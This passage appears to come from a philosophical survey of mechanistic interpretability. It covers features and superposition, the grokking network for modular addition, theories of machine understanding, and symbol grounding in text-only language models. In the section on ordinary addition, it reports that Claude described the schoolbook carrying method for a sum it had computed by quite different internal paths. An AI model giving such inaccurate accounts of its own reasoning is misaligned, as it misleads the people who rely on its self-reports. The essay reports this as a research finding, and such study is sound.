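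*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a study of models with public weights, also found features with hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically generated labels often missed what those features did in counting. Such labels describe the text on which a feature is active, which may not be much help in working out what the feature does.

Other features also seem to need more than one direction. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits days better than a line because Sunday is next to Monday.

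### Several vehicles and several formats

Mallory argues that we should stop looking for a single vehicle or format of representation in a language model. The number that identifies a token is a mere name, since it doesn't resemble the word. A direction can carry content, and so can the distance between two vectors. Contents stored in the weights also differ from those in the activations. In the Dallas case, for example, the model has activations for Dallas and for Texas, but the link between them is in its trained weights.

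Mallory's argument about distances rests on the view, which Williams shares, that a relation between vehicles represents something only if the system uses it. Attention uses such a relation when it multiplies one token's query by another's key. An older recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one vector and has no operation that compares the vectors of different words. The two designs can therefore make different contents available, even if their activations carry the same information.

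The curve for line length looks analogue, since similar counts have similar vectors. An advantage of this format is that a small disturbance causes only a small error, so the model may mistake 75 characters for 76, but not for 12. Mallory calls a representation structural only if the system also uses the relations between its vehicles. By that standard, the curve becomes structural when attention heads twist it and compare it with the line width.

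Corey Maley denies that there are two kinds of representation here. A thermometer represents one quantity by another, and a photograph does the same in more dimensions. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Maley argues that both preserve a structure shared with their target, which is all that structural representation was supposed to be. Mallory accepts one of Maley's criticisms. He had required each vehicle to have a distinct content, but now agrees that a format can contain two vehicles with the same content. He still keeps the distinction between the two kinds, because one can add dimensions to a medium without adding any operation that uses them.

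Maley could reply that an unused dimension doesn't represent anything, so it isn't an example of a second kind of representation. The dispute may then be partly about words. Both sides can accept that the similarity between vectors affects what Claude computes only where some operation responds to it, and an intervention can test whether one does.

According to Sprevak and Fallon, Colin Klein accepts that language models can represent complex structures, such as causal or grammatical ones, but thinks the structures of their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours. A sum of directions fits this description because its order makes no difference and it contains no phrases inside other phrases. To distinguish "Ann loves Bob" from "Bob loves Ann", a model has to add something like the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found. Whether the result is still simple depends on whether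 one counts only the vectors or also the operations that interpret them.

### Whether the features belong to the network

An autoencoder's features could depend on how researchers trained it. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the random starting weights. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features reappeared from one run to the next. If each feature were a separate vehicle in the network itself, different runs should have found more of the same features.

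Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, accuse interpretability research of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing, and compare it to the early study of IQ. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman noticed correlations among test scores, used factor analysis to summarise them in a single number, and took that number to measure a real thing called intelligence. Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis will produce a factor from any set of variables. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. An autoencoder will likewise produce a set of features from any vectors, and its loss function rewards sparse features whether or not the network uses them.

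*Representation in large language models* gives a partial answer, because its conditions for representation, like Harding's, include use as well as correlation. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory, but does not represent that ink to someone using the map to find a street. Researchers can test for use more directly in a network than Spearman could in people, because they can raise or lower one feature and leave the rest of the network alone. The edits to the code-error feature are evidence of such use.

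This answers the charge that the features are mere correlations, but it does not show that the autoencoder divided the activations correctly. Intervening on a direction halfway between two features would presumably also change the output in an intelligible way, so two autoencoders could find different directions that all pass the test. For line length, the most plausible vehicle of representation is the whole curve, and the features are arbitrary segments of it. Different runs might divide the same curve in different places.

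Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more realist view. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so there is a fact about how well an explanation fits. The view doesn't require that autoencoders already find the best explanation.

### Are the units readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire raised a challenge from the opposite side. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on single units too soon. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition, but he now thinks that he and others misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, his new explanation of the unit for cats and cars is that it responds to a V shape that both contain.

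Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. Each unit has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. He says that many apparently unrelated responses grew out of one another during training. For example, one unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

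The estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. That can be hard to judge. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a device that measures entropy. It would respond both when a system got warmer and when two gases mixed, and would seem to have two unrelated jobs to anyone who lacked the concept of entropy. Superposition is therefore only one possible explanation for responses that seem unrelated.

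Other work from 2026 gives some support to the return to units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that units in a transformer's hidden layers form as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and traced circuits through them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's specialised units, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some units with genuinely unrelated responses.

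Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units add to the running vector instead of what activates them. One unit adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, though the inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

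A network can be hard to understand even when each of its units is readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can follow that many units at once, even if each has a short description. The computer scientist Chris Potts, quoted in *Media Monitor*, also dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

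The two approaches are more compatible than they seem, because they mostly concern different parts of the network. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet came from the running vector, where no unit's direction is special. Cammarata and his colleagues study the hidden layers, where the non-linear step acts on each unit separately. Units could be good vehicles in the hidden layers and poor ones in the running vector, as Mallory's pluralism allows.

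### From features to beliefs

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge represents the bridge without representing any claim about it. David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious programme, propositional interpretability, which would interpret AI systems through attitudes such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to rain. Its central challenge is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. A log built from current features would contain entries like "Dallas" and "Texas", but it would not show whether the system believed that Dallas was in Texas, supposed it for the sake of argument, or was quoting someone else.

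Researchers have looked for beliefs by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. Friedman and Duede report that one such probe, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later attributed such failures to two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose sign flips when a statement contains a negation.

Suppose, for example, that true affirmative statements lie at (1, 1.5) and false ones at (−1, −1.5). A probe trained on them may learn to take the dot product with (1, 1.5), which gives 3.25 for the true statements and −3.25 for the false ones. The true statement "Paris is not in Spain" lies at (1, −1.5), because negation flips the sign of the second coordinate. The probe scores it 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 and classifies it as false. A probe that used only the first coordinate would classify all three cases correctly.

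Even a probe that works on every statement might be detecting what experts commonly say rather than beliefs. Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe could not distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as settled for a practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance tends to change with the stakes, while belief is supposed to respond to evidence, so telling them apart requires observing behaviour in different situations. Friedman and Duede conclude that the study of behaviour should come first and that internal methods should contribute to it.

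According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nick Shea adds that an agent's representations must be fairly coherent, and that something in the agent must keep them coherent. Researchers could not then attribute beliefs to an agent one at a time, the way they identify features.

Friedman and Duede are right that no single probe can establish a belief, but neither can behaviour when different processes lead to the same answer. A model might answer "Austin" by first identifying Texas as the state Dallas is in, or only because it has learned to produce "Austin" after "Dallas". Asking about other cities would help distinguish these processes, unless the model had learned those answers separately too. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California tests the intermediate step directly, but researchers still have to check the model's behaviour to see whether the replacement worked.

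## A network that learned modular addition, and understanding a rule

A system can get a sum right because it has memorised the answer or because it has a procedure that works for any sum. If it has seen the sums before, nobody can tell which from its answers alone. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer that first memorised answers and much later acquired a procedure. They worked out the procedure from the network's weights. Philosophers have since used this network to ask what it would take for a machine to understand a rule.

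### From memorising to generalising

The task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. One adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. So 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, each a separate token, and it had to choose one of the 113 possible answers. The tokens were arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input showed that 38 comes after 37.

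The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called "grokking", in 2022.

Grokking depended on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that only weights that remain useful stay large. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks memorised the training sums and never generalised. With enough training data, the networks learned to solve the unseen sums at the same time as the training sums.

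### Adding angles

The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. If 113 points are evenly spaced around it, each step is 360°/113, or about 3.19°. The number 100 is then at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°, which add up to 477.9°. Subtracting a full turn of 360°, which is equivalent to subtracting 113, leaves 117.9°, the position of 37.

The network represents each number by its coordinates on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 360° × k/113. The whole number k is the frequency, and k = 1 gives the circle just described. To add two angles, the network uses identities from school trigonometry:

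cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates are (0.75, −0.66) for 100 and (−0.94, 0.35) for 50. The identities combine these to give (−0.47, 0.88), the coordinates of 37. This requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which an ordinary layer can't do directly. Attention can help because its weights depend on the input.

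The network then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a full turn. For c = 37, the angle is 113 steps, which is a full turn, so 37 gets the highest score.

With k = 1, however, 38 scores cos(3.19°) = 0.9985. The network would need very large weights to magnify such a small difference, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Any other single frequency has the same problem. For example, since 113 is prime, k = 14 also spaces the numbers evenly around the circle, but in a different order. The neighbours of 37 are then 29 and 45, which both score 0.9985.

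Adding up the scores from several frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that is close to 37 on one circle is usually far from it on another. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores if all five count equally. The wrong answers 53 and 21, which have the same scores as each other, come closest to 37 in total score.

| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 53 |
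|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

### Taking the network apart

Several measurements support this account. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors for the 113 numbers. Only six frequencies contributed significantly, and later parts of the network used five of them. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

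The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means deleting part of a network to see what it contributes. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the loss. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. The researchers also identified ten directions in the hidden layer, two for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

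Nanda and colleagues then applied such deletions to versions of the network from different points in training. They measured the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and the loss on the training sums when they removed only those five.

| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely on the five frequencies more and more, but still did badly on unseen sums |
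| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums shot up |

The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause. The network had largely learned the procedure before its answers improved, and the memorised material apparently caused the delay by interfering. These measures work only in hindsight, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

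### Other ways to do the same sums

A network that does modular addition perfectly need not do it this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the average of the two points:

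½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

The same holds for the sines. All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only has to find the right line. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, instead of products. Zhong and colleagues call the method the Pizza because the regions closest to each line look like slices. The score for an answer c is

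|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, the average is at the centre and the factor is zero. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. The network made up for this by using several circles. With one circle it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

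Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method at once, and others used methods without circles. Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle would predict this variety, since the task is easy enough to have many solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract algorithm behind all these methods.

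Two methods can also seem more different than they are when researchers describe one of them in the wrong terms. Networks that learned to *multiply* modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so multiplying 6 by 4 means multiplying the third power by the fourth. Adding the exponents gives the seventh power, which is 3. When the researchers measured frequencies in terms of exponents, they found that the networks used only a few.

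Language models combine quite different methods even for ordinary addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, based on Anthropic's circuit tracing. One path estimates that the sum is around 92, another finds that its last digit is 5, and a third finds that its last two digits are 95, which together favour 95. But when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts that explain it and to add by predicting the answers to sums, and this training did not require its explanation to match its method.

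### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, connects names and pictures of the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features to represent facts, like the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also track facts as they change, as the Othello transformer does with the board. Principled understanding connects many facts to a rule that generates them.

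Beckmann and Queloz use the modular addition network as their main example of principled understanding. At first the network had only a collection of facts such as 55 + 71 = 13. It later learned a procedure that produces all of these and also the sums it had never seen. They treat this ability to generalise and the compression of many examples into one rule as the signs of principled understanding.

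Beckmann and Queloz also call language models "strange minds", because these models typically run many different mechanisms in parallel. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path makes sports in general more likely as answers, while another links the name to basketball. Relying on so many mechanisms counts against understanding if, as many philosophers and scientists have held, the deepest understanding explains the most with the fewest principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need parsimony because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind at once, whereas a language model can use that many together and so doesn't need a single elegant rule.

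That reply fits badly with their own account of principled understanding, which treats compression as one of its signs. One rule compresses the facts more than a thousand rules of thumb do. A single rule that covers every case also works where none of the rules of thumb applies, so parsimony does more than save memory. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge in a note that Kumar and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that messy mechanisms limit generalisation, creativity and learning.

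### A definition that does not require a human mind

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately undemanding definition of understanding that could apply to people, machines or organisations. A system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions: it contains an adequate model of the target; the model tracks the property without memorising it; stable "bridge principles", such as the rule for turning numbers into tokens, link the model to the target; and the system itself can use the model to derive predictions.

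Freeborn separates tracking from memorising partly by compression. If L is the length of the shortest description of something, a hypothesis H compresses the data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(D | H) is what remains to be specified about the data once one has the hypothesis. Listing all 12,769 sums' answers takes about 87,000 bits, whereas the rule for modular addition takes a line or two. The network as a whole is not compact at all, since it has about 226,000 weights, far more than there are answers. Freeborn's criterion therefore has to apply to the pattern the network has learned, which the ablations show to involve just five frequencies, instead of to the full list of weights.

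Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks that neural networks often have it in a "fractured" form. They track real patterns, but with unnatural variables and without a small set of unifying principles. He illustrates the lack of unity with Ioannis Votsis's idea of a "monstrous" hypothesis, whose parts do not support each other. The network's success on one sum became a reason to expect success on another only after grokking, because the same circuit then handled both.

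Freeborn illustrates the importance of variables with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A network that predicted the planet's position in the sky directly from the date captured some real regularities, but it had no way to represent an orbit. A second system had an ellipse built in and only had to learn its dimensions. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. He admits that one can ask how much of the credit belongs to the network and how much to the people who gave it the ellipse.

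### The case against calling it understanding

Some sceptics compare language models to Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. The comparison fits the modular addition network before grokking but not afterwards, when the network has a procedure instead of a table.

A mechanical clock is a harder comparison, because it also adds by rotation. If the hour hand starts at 3 and moves forward ten hours, it points to 1. The clock memorises nothing, the dial links its hand to the hours, and it works for every pair of numbers. It seems to meet all four of Freeborn's conditions, yet nobody thinks a clock understands arithmetic. One could reply that a clockmaker designed the clock, whereas the network found its method from examples. That difference matters if the question is whether the network *learned* something. But someone could set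 the same weights by hand, and that network would add in the same way.

The trained network also can't do things we expect of a person who understands modular addition, such as switching to a 12-hour clock, recognising the same rule in the days of the week, or saying why the rule works. Freeborn agrees that nothing suggests the network has a general grasp of arithmetic. Claude has almost the reverse problem, since it can explain how to add but its explanation doesn't describe how it added. People often can't describe what they do either, and Freeborn gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without using Newton's equations. But the physicist would not normally claim to have solved the equations to make the catch.

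In people, the abilities to get new cases right, explain the rule and apply it elsewhere usually go together, so we can call all three "understanding". These networks can have some of these abilities without the others. Saying which ones a network has is more informative than arguing over whether it understands, and Beckmann and Queloz also recommend moving on from that yes-or-no question.

### A mechanism, or one story among many

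The account of the modular addition network describes a mechanism in Kaplan and Craver's sense, with parts, activities and organisation. The parts are the number vectors, the attention heads and groups of hidden units, with each group handling one frequency. The account also describes what each part contributes and in what order. Ablation adds the kind of causal evidence that the comparisons between convolutional networks and monkey brains lacked.

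The philosopher Chandra Sripada claims that work of this kind ends our bewilderment about minds. It does remove one source, by showing step by step how a system trained only on examples can get new cases right. But explaining one small network with one task took a lot of manual work, and the explanation doesn't address other puzzles about minds, such as why anything has conscious experience.

Researchers also risk finding an algorithm in a network that isn't really there. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, if any mapping is allowed, every ordinary object counts as carrying out every simple computation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for neural networks and causal abstraction, a method in which researchers map a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. They then swap in values from another input, as Wu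 and colleagues did with their programs, and check whether the network and the algorithm still give the same output.

Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted mapping can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's steps itself.

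They showed that this can happen in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". A powerful non-linear mapping matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy. It also worked for models too small to learn the task. Linear mappings followed the models' actual performance more closely. The non-linear mapping failed when the test sentences contained new names, so one way to catch a spurious match is to require that it generalise.

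The theorem poses little threat to the account of modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues used sines and cosines, which can't do the addition by themselves. The same kind of evidence allowed Zhong and colleagues to rule out the Clock for one of their networks, whereas an unrestricted mapping would have matched both algorithms to both networks. Allowing only linear mappings doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because networks may encode some things non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small recurrent networks that do, but reports that by 2025 nobody had found a variable encoded this way in a large pretrained language model.

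Even a correct account of one network may explain little about others. Freeborn describes a dispute over whether this makes such accounts poor explanations. Prasetya argues that it does, because under Philip Kitcher's theory, a good explanation reuses a few patterns of reasoning, but every trained network needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet reply that an explanation can be less unifying than Newton's and still be an explanation.

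Some researchers hope that a theory of training will provide unity instead. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a "learning mechanics" that would relate to the study of circuits as physics does to biology. It would predict averages and overall trends, not what each unit does. For example, they describe how sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss, tends to rise during training to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stay near that value.

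A loss with a single weight θ shows why 2/η is the threshold for stability. If the loss is ½sθ², where s is the sharpness, its slope is sθ, and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes θ to (1 − ηs)θ. With a step size of 0.1 and a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so θ overshoots zero by more every time. If the sharpness is below 20, which is 2/η, θ converges to zero.

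This law holds for many networks and doesn't describe what any of them computes, so it isn't an alternative to an account of a particular circuit. A theory of training might one day predict when a network will stop memorising, which Nanda and colleagues could not do. But Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted cases, and a one-layer transformer that only adds modulo 113 may well be one of them.

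## Text-only models and whether their states are about the world

A network can add modulo 113 without its numbers standing for anything outside the sums. A language model writes about coconuts, capital cities and rainstorms, and people read its sentences as claims about those things. But a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with what it writes about. Some linguists and philosophers conclude that any meaning its sentences have comes from the people who read them.

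### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. To illustrate this "symbol grounding problem", he imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese words, so the learner could never find out what any of them stood for. Someone who already knew what about a thousand of the words stood for could learn the rest from definitions, so not every word has to be tied directly to things in the world.

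Language models process vectors instead of symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this doesn't explain how a model's states could be about the world, since a vector calculated from other vectors seems no more connected to actual coconuts than a definition of "coconut" is.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known modern form in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself, sending whatever the other would probably have sent. It can reply suitably to a message about coconuts, but it cannot connect the signal with the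 fruit.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away sooner or later, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice. The argument then has to work even if the octopus's answers are perfect. It has three premises:

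1. Words and internal states are about things in the world only if something connects them to those things.
2. A text-only model has access only to words and the patterns in which they occur.
3. Those patterns don't supply the connection.

If all three are true, neither the model's words nor its internal states are about the world. But what is true of the model's words may not be true of its states. The word "Paris" on a printed page refers to Paris even though the paper has no internal states that represent anything, and a rat's brain can represent a maze even though rats have no words.

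### Whether a model's words refer

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who has only heard that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still ask a question about him. On their view, a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to an occasion when somebody gave that person the name.

Millière and Buckner describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this view to language models. If ignorance and error don't prevent a speaker from referring to something, a model's lack of contact with coconuts may not prevent the model from referring to them. The model only has to belong to a linguistic community whose use of "coconut" goes back to coconuts. By the same reasoning, the octopus's signal refers to coconuts because the octopus picked it up from people talking about them.

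Kripke also required that people who pick up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has started a new chain. Gary Ostertag doubts that language models meet this condition, because it is unclear whether they can intend anything. Steffen Koch answers that their design serves the same function as the intention, because engineers build models to reproduce past patterns of use, which keeps a name attached to what it has always named. Jessica Pepp rejects the condition. She cites cases where people refer to something without meaning to, and the way children use names, and concludes that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

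Koch's answer works well for "Napoleon" in an essay about Waterloo. It is harder to apply when a user mentions that her aardvark is called Napoleon, because Kripke's condition also distinguishes continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one. Here the model has to depart from the usual use and follow the user's. Models generally manage this, so something in them distinguishes the two uses. It must be something in how they process the prompt, since a general tendency to reproduce past use would favour the emperor.

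Pepp's condition is very easy to meet. The names in a photocopied atlas refer to cities, but nobody thinks the photocopier is responsible for that. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend a similarly modest view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models are a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from the text that people wrote.

They also found that models can coin names, which is a problem for this view. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters and calls one of the towers "Wendle". Nobody has used the name for that tower before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. The model can also go on to describe Wendle's door and windows correctly before anyone has read its output, which counts against the reply that the reader does the naming.

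Lederman and Mahowald propose that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. A model that meets this standard can intend to name a tower. Pepp suggests a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind, one that doesn't depend on language. Both solutions credit the model with more than copying. The theory of inherited reference was attractive because it required no claims about what goes on inside a model, but it loses that advantage with newly coined names.

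### Meaning from the links between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that meaning requires a connection to things. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although it is hard to say what "justice" refers to and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing. According to conceptual role semantics, such concepts get their meaning from their connections to other concepts. For example, a perpetual motion machine would run forever without fuel and violate the laws of physics, and anyone who offers to sell one is probably a fraud. Text is full of evidence about such connections, so a model can learn them from text alone.

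The theory suits some words well. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meanings of "and" and "or" may consist entirely in their roles. For most words, however, roles don't fully determine meaning. North is opposite south, and a quarter turn clockwise from north is east. If "north" meant east, "east" meant south, "south" meant west and "west" meant north, all the relations between the words would still hold, so these relations don't determine which direction "north" refers to.

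A 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick is consistent with this view. They drew small worlds out of text characters and showed language models how a few direction words applied in them. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply related words it had not been shown, even in worlds the researchers had rotated. It seems to have represented how the directions were related and to have needed examples to determine which way they pointed.

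Ned Block, who developed conceptual role semantics in the 1980s, had reservations about it. He asked whether a concept's role is its content or only one of the things that determine its content. If every connection matters, someone who learns that coconuts float no longer means quite the same thing by "coconut", "palm" or "island". It is also hard to derive a sentence's truth conditions from relations among words. Block's own version of the theory included the links from perception to thought and from thought to action, which a text-only model lacks. Piantadosi and Hill can leave those links out, but a person would use them to tell which way is north.

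Inferentialists, who explain meaning by the inferences speakers are entitled to make, can accept much of this. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) treats truth and reference as part of language use, and concludes that models are connected to the world only through the people who supply their training data and feedback. Whether that is a defect depends on what human feedback can do.

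### Selecting states for true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can do a great deal. Their argument is about internal states, and it begins by rejecting Harnad's solution, which was to tie symbols to sensory representations. That connects one representation to another but leaves open what the sensory one is about. Tying a word to other words, to a database or to what two speakers have agreed on has the same problem. The relation that matters is "referential grounding", which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

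They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers collect these recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict how each one continues. The network's state for "football" would be linked to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Yet the network has only received recordings of other people's dealings with the world, just as a language model has only received their words. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but the network is still in the same position as the language model.

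Their two conditions for referential grounding come from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, and learning or evolution must have selected it for carrying that information.

For the first condition, they argue that the world shapes text because the people who write it live in the world. Human thought often depends on equally indirect links. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Williams raises the difficulty that people often use words for things that are absent, long gone or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But text also carries information that doesn't depend on what is nearby, such as the fact that coconuts grow on palms.

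The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true, so it seems to select states for tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for exceptions in narrow domains such as board games. Elsewhere, they rely mainly on companies' later tuning of models on human preferences.

Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, sometimes answers "Sydney" and sometimes "Canberra". Human raters, who have been instructed to value truth, rank the second answer higher. Engineers train another network, the reward model, to predict such rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Internal states that lead to "Canberra" survive this process because Canberra *is* the capital. They have therefore acquired the function of helping to produce true answers, and if one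 of them later leads to a false answer, it misrepresents.

A model doesn't have to be right very often for its states to be about the world. Prey animals frequently flee when there is no predator, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed predator, but their alarm is still about predators.

If this is correct, sensors aren't necessary for representing the world. They aren't sufficient either, because a network that receives images may have been selected only for tracking patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states were selected for. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrasted such robots with newer ones whose training combines images, language and movements. Some states in the newer systems survive training because they help the robot choose actions that produce a particular result in the world.

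Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why grounding would matter if it doesn't bring understanding. One answer is that grounding makes error possible. A grounded model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong about Australia, whereas the same answer from an ungrounded model is at worst an unlikely string of letters.

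### The world, or what people believe about it

Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue that this undermines the conclusion. It holds that training on text gives models states that represent which words occur together, and that tuning then shifts what these states represent towards human *beliefs*.

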